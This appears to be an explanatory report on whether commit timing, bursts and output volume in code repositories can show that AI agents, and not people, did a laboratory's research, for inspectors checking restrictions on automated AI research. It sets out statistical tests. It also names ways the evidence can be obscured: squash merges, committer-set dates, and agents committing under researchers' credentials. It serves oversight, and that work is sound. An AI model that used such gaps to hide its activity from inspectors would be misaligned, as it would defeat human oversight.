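# Commit timing, burst patterns and output volume as evidence of AI agent work

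## What an inspector wants to know and what a repository records

Anyone with access to a software project's version history can compute its commit timing, burst patterns and output volume. These statistics describe when changes to the code arrived, how closely one followed another, and how much code the project produced in a given period. Software researchers have used them for years to study programmers' habits. In AI governance, inspectors might also use them to check whether people or AI systems are doing an AI laboratory's research.

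Such a check would be needed under an international agreement that restricts automated AI research. No such agreement is in force, but automated AI research is growing. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and commits changes over many steps with little human input. Researchers at OpenAI use such agents throughout the day, often several at once, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). If the agreement existed and a laboratory declared that people do its research, an inspector would have to decide whether to believe the declaration. She could interview staff and ask for computing logs. She could also ask for the code repositories, where the laboratory keeps its programs and a history of every saved change.

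The repository can be useful evidence because the laboratory creates it in the ordinary course of work, dates nearly everything in it, and would find it hard to work without one. It could contradict the declaration, for instance if every member of a small team appeared to be writing code at four in the morning, night after night. The strength of that evidence would depend on what the dates mean and on exactly what the laboratory has denied.

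### One change, from edit to main branch

Suppose a laboratory uses Git, the most common version-control program, runs its own server for sharing code, and has staff review each other's changes before accepting them. On a Tuesday afternoon, a researcher corrects two lines in the program that trains a model. Saving the file on her laptop leaves no trace in Git. At 14:20 she makes a commit, a set of changes that Git records with an author, a message and timestamps. At 15:05 she makes another, which adds a test.

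Both commits exist only on her laptop until 17:30, when she pushes (sends) them to the server on a branch separate from the main one and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared codebase, usually after review. On Wednesday morning a colleague reads it and asks for a clearer variable name. She changes the name in a third commit at 10:10 and pushes it at once. The colleague approves and merges the request at 11:40.

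The commits an inspector later finds on the main branch depend on how the colleague merged them. An ordinary merge keeps all three commits with their own times. A squash merge combines them into one new commit, so the main branch shows a single change dated Wednesday 11:40. Evidence of Tuesday's work then remains only in the server's record of the pull request, for as long as the laboratory keeps that record. A squash merge also hides a burst, meaning a run of commits separated by much shorter intervals than is usual for that person or project. If an agent had made forty commits in ten minutes, the main branch would still show one. An inspector who accepts only a copy of the main branch may therefore be missing most of the timing evidence, so she should also ask for the pull request records.

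Each commit also carries a name and email address to identify who made it. Git takes both from a settings file on the computer and does not check them. If the researcher had told a coding agent on her laptop to make the correction, the commits could still have carried her name. Some agents add a line to the commit message that names them as co-author, but a user can switch this off. The server requires a login, so its log shows which account pushed the commits, but an agent that uses the researcher's credentials logs in as the researcher.

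### Three times for the same change

Git records two times in every commit. The author date is when someone first made the change, and the committer date is when someone last wrote the commit in its present form. The two dates start out the same for the Tuesday 14:20 commit, but they differ once someone rewrites the history. Suppose the researcher rebases her branch on Wednesday, before the merge, which means that Git replays her commits on top of her colleagues' newer work. All three commits keep their author dates, but their committer dates are now within a second or so of each other. An inspector who plotted the committer dates would see a burst of work that didn't happen, while the author dates would still show a person working at an ordinary pace.

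Both dates come from the clock of the computer that makes the commit, and the person committing can set either to any value with a standard Git option. When someone squashes commits through the server's web page, the server usually makes the new commit and dates it from its own clock. Those dates are more trustworthy, but they show only when the merge took place.

The time at which the server received the change is not part of the commit. The server logs it when a push arrives, and the person committing cannot set it, although she can choose when to push. In the example, the commits of 14:20 and 15:05 both arrived at 17:30. The log therefore shows the latest time at which a commit could have been created, but not the earliest. Its reliability also depends on who runs the server. An outside hosting company has no obvious reason to alter its logs for a customer, but a laboratory that hosts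 its own code, like the one in the example, controls the log too. In that case, all three times come from the organisation under inspection unless an outside party holds a copy of the log.

### Use, share and autonomy

An inspector might want the statistics to support any of three claims, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The claim about use is that agents wrote at least some of the code. The claim about share is that agents wrote a particular proportion of it, say 70 per cent. The claim about autonomy is that agents did the work without human direction.

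The claim about use is the easiest to support. If commits under one person's name follow each other faster than anyone could type them, software probably made them. The inspector still has to exclude bots, which are conventional scripts that commit on a schedule or in response to an event, without a language model. A claim about share is harder to support, because she must classify every commit and know how often she misclassifies them. It would also be less revealing than it sounds, because some laboratories already publish such shares.

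The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure its share of the research. In a July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa considered a case in which code output grows eightfold and coding had previously taken half of a researcher's time. Under a standard economic production function, the researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but any estimate of research output from lines of code requires assumptions of this kind.

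A restriction on *automated* research would presumably depend on how autonomously the agents work, but Git records only the changes that result from an instruction, not the instruction itself. Two more invented laboratories illustrate the problem. In one, a researcher spends the day deciding which experiments to run, writes a detailed specification for each, and leaves eight agents to carry them out overnight. In the other, an agent picks the question, designs the experiments and runs them while everyone is at home. Both repositories could show the same sixty commits, at the same hours and of the same size, even though only the second laboratory has automated its research in the sense relevant to the agreement.

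Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that the real cases look more like the former, or did until recently. The company's September post says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. Researchers who worked on its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they identified as central, while models helped to implement them. This had changed somewhat by GPT-6.2 Astra in November. One pretraining researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with identifying key insights during joint work. Another said that the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Commit times and commit counts probably could not have registered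 that change. These are a company's statements about itself, and an inspector need not accept them, but they do show that heavy use of agents is compatible with human direction.

The repository also records some kinds of agent work much better than others. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Writing code nearly always produces a commit, but monitoring a training run may not. So of these three kinds of work, agents most often complete monitoring alone, and an inspector is least likely to find it in the repository.

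Skill at coding also does not mean that an agent can do research from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent frontier models could discover a new training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had not seen. The best attempts reached 15 per cent of the human-written paper's improvement, although the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result about one technique, but as of October 2026 it gives an inspector some reason to interpret a repository full of agent commits as delegated coding before considering autonomous research.

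Open-source maintainers already distinguish between AI use and AI autonomy. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of project policies, found projects that accept contributions written with AI but forbid those from unsupervised agents. One of them, starship, prohibits any agent that operates in an automated loop without supervision.

To support a claim about autonomy, an inspector would need a record of what people told the agents to do. Such a record is feasible, since the research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps an append-only log under version control. The agent commits its plans before it runs the experiments that use them, and it logs every input from a human or supervising agent, by type, and every call to a language model. An inspector with this kind of log could count human interventions directly and would hardly need to infer anything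 from commit times. But an ordinary repository contains no such log, and a laboratory with something to hide would not volunteer one.

### Activity statistics among the proposed checks

The inspector's task resembles one described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would let smaller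 runs reach the same capability. To check the research restrictions, governments would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, and inspectors would confirm that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practicable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

That argument is weaker if AI systems do the research, as Scher (2026) accepts in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force, and he notes that they are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Both works would restrict research by its subject, regardless of who or what performs it. Under such a treaty, it would still matter whether a person or an AI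 system wrote the code, because interviews with a few thousand scientists give much less assurance once software can do the scientists' work.

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify research restrictions. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern laboratories that have declared themselves to the authorities, five concern the use of known AI chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The paper never discusses statistics on commit timing, bursts, change size or output volume, but several of the methods would still give an inspector access to the same data.

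Scher ranks the checks on declared laboratories by informally weighing their costs and benefits, and puts AI-assisted code review first. An AI system would screen all production and research code, and possibly experiment logs and documents, and would report only findings relevant to compliance. Because this review checks what the code does, it is plainly the better tool for enforcing a treaty that prohibits certain subjects. A forbidden training algorithm violates such a treaty no matter when or how quickly it was written. The review is less useful for enforcing a rule against automation, since an agent and a person can write exactly the same correction.

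Activity statistics fit more naturally under recordkeeping, where a laboratory would keep an auditable record of code changes, meeting notes and computing workloads, and hand over selected parts on request. Scher considers this easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. He also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code. If an outside party held the signatures, the laboratory could not rewrite its history unnoticed, although it could still enter false times initially.

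Employee monitoring would give inspectors records to compare with the commits. Scher suggests installing monitoring software on researchers' work devices under inspectors' oversight, which would go beyond existing corporate practice, and using controlled workplaces that log network activity and door entries. A commit at three in the morning is weak evidence of AI agent work by itself, but it is stronger if the door log shows that its supposed author left at seven the evening before and the monitoring software shows that her laptop was off.

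Since September 2026 the idea of measuring automated research has moved from treaty drafts into the laboratories' own policies. In a November post, OpenAI argues that governments should require laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. Anthropic has committed to embedded third-party evaluators as part of its call to pace the frontier, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Such evaluators could in principle read a repository as an inspector would.

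The nearest thing to a trial so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which McCandlish describes as separate from that commitment. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. It judged the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing, and asked the company to report other kinds of evidence. METR obtained much more evidence for the new assessment. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The summary includes lines of code and pull requests across the company and for some research teams, spending on agents, internal documents on autonomous research contributions, and about 15 interviews. It does not mention commit times.

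METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR had the pull request figures, but it still attributed its answer about human direction to staff. It wrote that "we were told" the speed-up came primarily from AI assistance and not from fully autonomous contributions, with some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the code figures contributed to METR's other conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

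## Setting a baseline for human working hours and bursts

An inspector needs to know what human work looks like in the same kind of record before calling a commit pattern suspicious. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) is the most useful study of programmers' hours. It was part of research on stress, and it measured when programmers ordinarily work to help determine whether commit times could reveal overwork. The study used more than 700,000 commits from 86 open-source projects hosted by the Mozilla and Apache foundations and from one product of a Finnish company. Today's coding agents did not exist in 2018, so bots are the only automation likely to have contaminated the data.

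### When programmers commit

Claes and colleagues estimated each project's working day from its commits instead of assuming nine to five. For every minute of the day at which someone had made a weekday commit, they counted the weekday commits in the next eight hours, then kept the eight-hour period with the highest count. The median start was 10:03, and about nine in ten projects worked from 10:00 to 18:00, give or take an hour. At the Finnish company, they also checked the method against the developers' chat messages, and the working days estimated from chat and from commits started within 15 minutes of each other.

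On average, a project made 60 per cent of its commits in its busiest eight hours (standard deviation 12 percentage points, range 31 to 91 per cent). Adding an hour at each end raised the average only to 68 per cent. A typical human project therefore makes about 40 per cent of its commits outside its own working day. Some of these come at night, when activity in the Mozilla and Apache projects was still roughly a quarter of its daytime peak.

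These percentages do not quite match the usual definition of the working-hours share, which is the fraction of *weekday* commits that fall in the busiest eight-hour period of the day. That share can't be lower than a third, because a day has only three eight-hour periods. A minimum of 31 per cent is therefore possible only if Claes and colleagues also counted weekend commits in the total. Counted that way, even activity would give a share of 24 per cent, because five eight-hour days make up 40 of the week's 168 hours. If a tenth of a project's commits fell at weekends, their average of 60 per cent would correspond to 67 per cent under the usual definition.

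Projects also combine people with very different habits. To study individuals, Claes and colleagues calculated how much of each developer's work fell in each of the 168 hours of the week for the most active tenth of developers. These 1,108 people had at least 95 commits each and had made 88 per cent of all commits. The researchers grouped similar profiles using k-means clustering, and settled on three groups because any more were tiny and noisy. Two groups, containing 66 per cent of the developers, kept office hours, with one starting about an hour later than the other. The remaining third worked mostly between noon and midnight, at weekends as well as on weekdays.

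Whether someone is paid explains part of this difference. Mozilla employs many developers of its Firefox browser, while others volunteer. Claes and colleagues looked up the employment of the 278 most active Firefox developers and again sorted them into three groups by working pattern.

| Group | Developers | Weekly commits in the group's busiest eight hours | Paid by Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly office hours | 101 | 72% | 90% |
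| Intermediate | 131 | 53% | 88% |
| Mostly outside office hours | 46 | 34% | 50% |

One in ten of the paid developers belonged to the group that worked mostly outside office hours, compared with nearly half of the volunteers. Developers at the Finnish company, all of them employees, kept office hours more closely than those on any of the open-source projects. A laboratory's researchers are also employees, so an inspector might expect them to resemble the paid group. But half of Mozilla's paid developers were in the intermediate group, so employment doesn't guarantee regular hours.

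Later work suggests that the baseline also depends on the country. *Understanding the working time of developers in IT companies* (2020) compared commits from Chinese and American companies and found that the Chinese ones were more likely to keep long hours. Some Chinese technology companies have followed an unofficial schedule known as 996, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. A developer who committed evenly throughout those hours would still have a working-hours share of 67 per cent, since the busiest period would cover eight of her twelve hours. Even a sixteen-hour day would give 50 per cent. One identity's share can come close to a third only if its hours vary from day to day or more than one worker is using it.

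In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub measured the time between a user's first and last push of the day to a project's default branch (usually the main one) across over 35,000 paying organisations. On Wednesdays this span averaged 4.4 hours in the UK time zone and 8.3 hours in the US Pacific zone, and people in every zone studied also pushed at weekends. A full working day can produce a short span, because meetings and planning leave no pushes. The span also tends to lengthen when someone pushes more often, even if she works the same hours, which makes it unreliable for comparing a busy year with a quiet one.

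### Why people commit in bursts

People do many things in bursts, so a person might make forty commits in an hour and then none for a day. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) examined the e-mail of several thousand users. If a person were equally likely to send a message at every moment (a Poisson process), the intervals between messages would follow an exponential distribution, in which very long gaps are extremely rare. Barabási found that users instead sent several messages in quick succession and then none for a long time. An interval ten times as long as another was about a tenth as likely.

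He attributed this to how people choose what to do next. In his model, a person keeps a list of tasks, each with a priority, and always does the one with the highest priority. She completes high-priority tasks almost at once, while low-priority ones may wait a very long time. In simulations, the waiting times had the same distribution as the e-mail intervals, even when the list contained only two tasks. When the simulated person chose tasks at random, the waiting times were exponentially distributed.

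One weakness of the model is that it describes how long a task waits, while an inspector sees the time between completed actions. Goh and Barabási (2008) acknowledge this difference in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* and leave such models off their chart comparing real activities.

*A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2008) explains e-mail timing more simply, by the fact that people sleep, take weekends off and work in sessions. In the model, the chance of starting a session varies with the time of day and the day of the week. During a session, messages follow one another at a much faster, constant average rate. Nights and weekends produce the long gaps between messages, and sessions produce the short ones.

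They tested both explanations on 394 e-mail accounts at a European university over 83 days. At the 5 per cent significance level, they rejected their own model for one user, and for 344 users they rejected a simple heavy-tailed distribution of the kind Barabási described. Their model is much more flexible because it takes each user's daily and weekly rhythms and session lengths from that user's own data. They allowed for this in the test, but a good fit is still less surprising than for a simpler model. A follow-up, *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (Anteneodo and Malmgren, 2009), also supports the explanation from sessions and daily cycles, though it calls the origin of these patterns controversial.

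Under either explanation, an inspector should expect bursts from people. If Malmgren and colleagues are right, she should also expect some agents to be less bursty than people, because an agent that works through the night has no long gaps for sleep.

### Measuring burstiness

The usual measure is the burstiness parameter, B, which Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit to Goh and Barabási. If m is the mean of the intervals between commits and s is their standard deviation, then

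B = (s − m) / (s + m).

B is −1 for a perfectly regular series, 0 for a Poisson process, and close to 1 for an extremely bursty series.

Suppose a script makes eleven commits exactly 100 minutes apart. Then m is 100, s is 0, and B is (0 − 100) / (0 + 100) = −1. A researcher also makes eleven commits in the same total time, but she makes ten of them between 16:00 and 17:30, ten minutes apart, and the last at 08:40 the next morning. Nine of her intervals are 10 minutes long and one is 910 minutes long, so m is again 100. But s is 270, and B is (270 − 100) / (270 + 100), or about 0.46. Her B is higher only because she finished a piece of work and went home for the night before starting again.

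Kim and Jo show that B has a serious flaw in short series, because its highest possible value depends on the number of events. With only ten intervals, B cannot exceed 0.5 however extreme the pattern, so the researcher's 0.46 is almost the maximum. They propose a corrected measure. If r is s divided by m and n is the number of intervals, it is

A = (√(n+1) × r − √(n−1)) / ((√(n+1) − 2) × r + √(n−1)).

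This measure gives −1 for regular series, 0 for random ones and 1 for extremely bursty ones, whatever their length, and it gives the researcher 0.91. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) proposes another alternative to B, meant to miss fewer bursty series. An inspector using any of these measures should compare people with similar numbers of commits.

Commits have the same general pattern as e-mail. *Dynamics of Open-Source Software Developer's Commit Behavior* (Ma, Wu and Xu, 2013) found that in four Apache projects, over 80 per cent of the intervals between a project's commits were shorter than a day, while a few were longer than a week. *Bursts and Triggers* (Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues, 2025) calculated B for 51 open-source projects whose histories end by November 2024, before most coding agents appeared. The projects averaged 0.54, and all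 scored above 0.19. Individual developers averaged 0.39. Shuffling the times of all the commits within each project lowered the individual average to 0.13, which suggests that the bursts come from how people work and not just from how much they commit.

The individual average was also much higher for the most active tenth of developers (0.46) than for all developers (0.12). Qarkaxhija and colleagues attribute the difference to occasional contributors, whose commits are less bursty. Kim and Jo's result suggests that some of the difference is an artefact, because a developer with only three intervals cannot score above 0.17.

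Developers also set off one another's bursts. Qarkaxhija and colleagues looked for cases where a developer committed unusually soon, by her own past standards, after someone else edited her code. Chains of these quick responses were more common than expected by chance in 28 of the 51 projects, though that count ranged from 12 to 42 depending on the thresholds. A team-wide burst may therefore mean only that colleagues are reacting to one another's changes.

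### Why each person and time zone needs a baseline

Combining people in different time zones can make ordinary office hours look like round-the-clock work. Suppose a laboratory has three offices whose eight-hour working days start eight hours apart. Each office makes 100 weekday commits, 60 during its own working hours and 40 spread evenly over the other sixteen hours. Each eight-hour block then has 100 commits in total, 60 from the office at work and 20 from each of the other two.

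| Block (universal time) | Office A | Office B | Office C | All offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–08:00 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 08:00–16:00 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| 16:00–24:00 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

Every block contains exactly a third of the combined total, as it would if agents were working evenly around the clock. If the inspector uses local time instead, each office's working-hours share is again 60 per cent.

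She can often do this from the commits themselves, because Git stores each date with the computer's offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). But an offset does not identify an office. *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (2022) notes that offsets change with daylight saving time and depend on each country's rules. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter and four in summer, so an inspector who sorted commits by offset alone would split one New York office into two. Offsets may also be missing or wrong. Claes and colleagues found that many old Apache commits had no time zone, probably because the commits were imported from an earlier system, and discarded the early part of those histories. An inspector could check the offsets against a laboratory's staff list that gives each person's location and travel dates.

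Even within one office, an average hides important differences between people. Suppose two colleagues each make 50 per cent of their commits this month between 10:00 and 18:00. This is a large change for the one who normally makes 72 per cent in those hours, but no change for the one who normally makes 50 per cent. Claes and colleagues reached the same conclusion about stress and recommended a baseline for each individual. Project figures can't serve as individual baselines for bursts either, since a B of 0.54 would be average for a project in Qarkaxhija and colleagues' data but high for a person.

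*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's developers, provides a practical model. It assigned each developer a reference hour based on their weekday activity in 2024, then counted subsequent activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from that time. This avoids flagging developers merely because they habitually start late or have always worked from another time zone. The method would still produce false alarms when people move abroad or change their routines.

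Individual baselines require a lot of data. If a developer's true working-hours share is 60 per cent, a sample of 95 commits would typically miss it by about 5 percentage points, and the error would exceed 10 points about one time in twenty. With 400 commits, the typical error would be about 2.5 points. These calculations assume that commit times are independent. People commit in bursts, so one late night can add a dozen commits, and the real errors would be larger. An inspector could reduce this problem by counting work sessions instead of commits.

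### Which period to use

A laboratory's own commit history is the obvious baseline for human work, but its recent history probably already includes work by agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, dates the first commits by the coding agent Devin to December 2024. By October 2025, GitHub's Copilot agent alone had made more than 1.1 million commits in over 85,000 projects. Another sample in the census, from December 2025 to April 2026, contained nearly 1.8 million commits attributable to AI. These counts cover only identifiable agent work in public code, so they can't show when a particular laboratory began using agents, but a company that builds them may well have started before its customers. An inspector who used 2025 as the human baseline could end up comparing one year of agent work with another.

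*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits containing AI-generated code were only slightly more likely to fall outside working hours, so the hour of a commit might not be enough to tell whether it contains AI-generated code.

Older baselines have different problems. Many programmers began working from home during the pandemic. *Work Schedules Adjusted to Pandemic-Induced Remote Work* (NBER, 2022) describes a study by the economists Grant McDermott and Benjamin Hansen, who compared the activity of 15 million GitHub users in 2020 with the previous five years. The move to remote work initially lengthened the average user's working week by over 15 per cent and shifted some work to unusual hours. A baseline from 2019 could therefore make an ordinary remote worker look abnormal, and human commits have changed in other ways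 since 2020.

A project's working hours can change even without a pandemic. Claes and colleagues divided each project's history into two halves with equal numbers of commits. Between the halves, the proportion of work done outside office hours rose by at least 5 percentage points in 18 projects, fell by at least 5 in 27, and changed by less in 46. In the Apache project Wicket, it rose from 30 to 50 per cent, years before coding agents were in use. An inspector who saw the same change at a laboratory today would need to rule out new staff, different management and a new office before attributing it to agents.

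The year 2024 is probably the best compromise as a baseline for most laboratories in 2026. It came after the worst disruption of the pandemic and before most coding agents, though many programmers already used AI tools that suggested code as they typed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* used the same year, and found that off-hours activity rose from 7 to 11 per cent of events after developers adopted AI. An inspector should also compare 2023 with 2024 for each person. If someone's share of activity during working hours moved by 8 percentage points between those years, a similar change in 2026 is very weak evidence of agent work.

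This works only for people who were already at the laboratory in 2024. If a laboratory has since doubled its staff, at least half of its current employees have no baseline there. An inspector could look at their earlier public commits, but the hours someone worked as a student or volunteer may be a poor guide to their hours as an employee. The inspector could instead compare new employees' commits with other records of when they work, such as chat messages or door entries. Chat logs and commits agreed at the Finnish company, which suggests that this approach is reasonable, provided that agents don't also send messages from employees' accounts.

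## Testing for round-the-clock work, missing rest periods and bursts

People sleep, and most employees take at least part of the weekend off. Once an inspector has a baseline for human hours, she can look for commit activity without these breaks. She should use author dates in local time and, where there are enough commits, test each identity (the name and email address on a set of commits) separately.

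### Working-hours share

The simplest test compares an identity's working-hours share (the fraction of its weekday commits made in the busiest eight hours) with the average of 60 per cent that Claes and colleagues found for human projects. Work spread evenly around the clock gives a share of 33 per cent. Suppose an identity has 50 weekday commits spread evenly over the day. If commits are independent, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of commits. For a share of 60 per cent and 50 commits, this is about 7 percentage points. The identity is 27 points below the human average, or about four standard errors, and chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

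This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the standard error measures only sampling error. Human projects also differ from one another, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so a share of 33 per cent is only a little over two standard deviations below their average. The share was even lower in Log4j, a human-run Apache logging project. Claes and colleagues divided its history into halves, and in each half only 31 to 32 per cent of commits fell in the busiest eight hours. The total probably includes weekend commits, so the work was less even than the figure suggests, but an inspector could easily mistake Log4j for a project run by agents. Its busiest period started at 17:15 in the first half and 09:45 in the second. When activity is fairly flat, a few commits can move the period by hours.

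The inspector can also mislead herself by searching for the busiest period in the commits she is testing. If an agent makes 50 commits at random times, some eight-hour period will contain more than a third of them by chance, typically around 45 per cent. The gap from the human average is then 15 points, or about two standard errors instead of four. To avoid this, she can find the busiest eight-hour period in the identity's 2024 commits and use the same hours for the new ones.

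Mixed work is harder to detect. In a second illustration, people make 80 per cent of a laboratory's commits and keep the average share of 60 per cent, while agents make the other 20 per cent, evenly around the clock. The combined share is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 33 ≈ 55 per cent.

Agents now make a fifth of the commits, and the share has fallen by only 5 points, well within the 12-point spread between projects. Under the same assumptions, agents would have to make about 45 per cent of the commits to lower an average laboratory's share by one standard deviation.

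Comparing the laboratory with its own past is more sensitive. With about 350 independent commits, a fall of 5 percentage points in the share would be two standard errors if the inspector knew the old share exactly. But she would still have to explain the fall, since some of the human projects that Claes and colleagues examined changed by as much.

### Circular tests of uniformity

An inspector can avoid choosing an eight-hour period by testing whether commits are spread evenly over the whole day. Ordinary averages don't work for this, because 23:59 and 00:01 are two minutes apart but their average is noon. Circular statistics solve the problem by placing each commit on a 24-hour clock face. A commit made t hours after midnight has the angle θ = 2πt/24, and the Rayleigh test calculates

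R = √((Σ cos θ)² + (Σ sin θ)²) / n.

R is 1 if every commit falls at the same time of day, and close to 0 if commits on opposite sides of the clock cancel out. If commits fell at random around the clock, the probability of an R at least this large would be roughly exp(−nR²).

A person who makes 60 per cent of her commits in one eight-hour period and spreads the rest evenly over the other sixteen hours has an R of about 0.33. With 50 independent commits, the probability of an R at least that large would be about 0.4 per cent if she worked evenly around the clock, so the inspector can reject that hypothesis for this identity.

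The Rayleigh test fails when a pattern has peaks on opposite sides of the clock. A researcher who commits only at seven in the morning and seven in the evening can have an R of zero. The Kuiper test detects this pattern. The inspector plots the cumulative fraction of commits through the day against the straight line that even activity would produce, then adds the greatest distance above the line to the greatest distance below it. The sum doesn't depend on which hour she counts as the start of the day. With 50 independent commits, a sum above about 0.24 rejects even activity at the 5 per cent level, and the researcher's two peaks give a sum of 0.5.

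Both tests can mislead in a large repository, because they detect any daily rhythm, however faint. Suppose a project has 10,000 commits. Agents made 90 per cent of them evenly around the clock, and people with the pattern described above made the rest. R is only 0.033, yet the Rayleigh test rejects even activity with a p-value of about 1 in 60,000. An inspector who took this as proof of human work would be wrong about most of the commits. In a small sample she could make the opposite mistake and infer agent work because the test didn't reject even activity, when there may simply be too few commits to detect a rhythm. She should therefore report R itself and compare it with the identity's R in the baseline year.

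### Allowing for work sessions

All the probabilities so far assume that commits are independent. But five commits made late one evening may all result from one decision to keep working, and an agent can turn a single instruction into a long series of commits. Counting each commit separately therefore overstates the significance of a result.

A standard correction divides the number of commits by the design effect,

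D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of commits per session and ρ is the correlation between commits in the same session. If 50 commits come from ten sessions of five, and each session falls entirely inside or entirely outside working hours, ρ is 1 and D is 5. The 50 commits are then worth only ten independent ones. The standard error of the working-hours share grows from 7 points to 15, and the 27-point gap in the first illustration shrinks from about four standard errors to fewer than two. The Rayleigh probability for the person with an R of 0.33 rises from 0.4 per cent to about 33 per cent.

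The inspector rarely knows ρ, but she can count sessions instead. She might start a new session whenever an identity has been inactive for two hours, and use only the time of each session's first commit. Or she can draw whole days at random from the record, with replacement, recalculate the share and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the results gives a standard error that allows for commits clustering in sessions. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly eight million commits, handles a similar problem by resampling whole repositories. If a laboratory has busy weeks before deadlines, the inspector should resample whole weeks instead of days, because a late night on Tuesday makes one on Wednesday more likely.

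### Longest daily gap

Sleep should leave a gap in a person's commits on most days. For each identity and each day, the inspector can measure the longest interval without a commit, then count the days when it was shorter than, say, five hours. Measuring each day from noon to noon keeps midnight from splitting the overnight gap.

Unlike the working-hours share, this test can detect a small amount of agent work. Suppose a researcher makes 20 commits between 10:00 and 18:00, and her agent makes four more under her name, at 21:00, midnight, 03:00 and 06:00. Her working-hours share falls only from 100 to 83 per cent, but her longest gap falls from sixteen hours to four. A month of such nights would be hard to explain as one person's work, though a single night is weak evidence.

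The main weakness is that an identity with few commits has long gaps whether or not anyone sleeps. If n commits fall at random around a 24-hour day, the longest gap averages

(24/n) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) hours.

If an agent makes ten commits at random times over 24 hours, the longest gap between them averages about seven hours, as long as a night's sleep. With twenty commits, the average falls to 4.3 hours. The test is therefore of little use for detecting a sleepless agent that commits fewer than about twenty times a day. Pooling a month of commits by hour of the day helps, but a person who works late only twice can fill hours that are normally empty.

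A better rule for a busy identity is to find the longest stretch in which successive commits are never more than four hours apart. A twenty-hour stretch might come from a person working before a deadline. At sixty hours, the inspector can be fairly confident that one person didn't make all the commits unaided. This rule also works in universal time, so travel between time zones doesn't affect it. It can't distinguish an agent from two colleagues who share an account, or from an ordinary script that saves results every three hours. It also misses agents whose work is divided among many identities, since each identity will have long gaps.

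### Weekend share

The weekend share is the number of Saturday and Sunday commits divided by all commits. If commits were spread evenly across the week, it would be two sevenths, or 29 per cent. Claes and colleagues found that weekend work varied widely among the most active Firefox developers. The group that mostly kept office hours made 1.7 per cent of its commits on Sundays, while the group that mostly worked outside office hours made 11.4 per cent of its commits on Saturdays.

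A high weekend share and a low working-hours share usually go together in human projects, so they are not independent signs of agent work. Claes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between a project's weekend activity and its weekday activity outside office hours, and one of 0.62 for individual developers with at least 100 commits. A developer who fails one test is therefore likely to fail the other, even if no agent is involved.

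The human baseline is also changing. Karyotakis and Talos (2025), in *TGIF*, report that night and weekend commits rose slightly but consistently over a decade in 4,549 GitHub repositories, especially in the early morning. Greater output can also increase off-hours activity in the record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* points out that each additional commit, review or pull request leaves a timestamp, so measures of working time exaggerate any real increase in hours. For example, a person who checks one result every Saturday may have left no record of it before, but may now produce a commit in the same visit with an agent's help.

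Weekends also differ between countries. Some have Friday and Saturday off, so an inspector who applies one weekend to every office will mistake ordinary workdays for weekends. Public holidays are another check, because a laboratory's staff take them together. If commits continue at the usual rate through a week when the office is closed, the inspector has reason to ask what produced them.

### Intervals between commits

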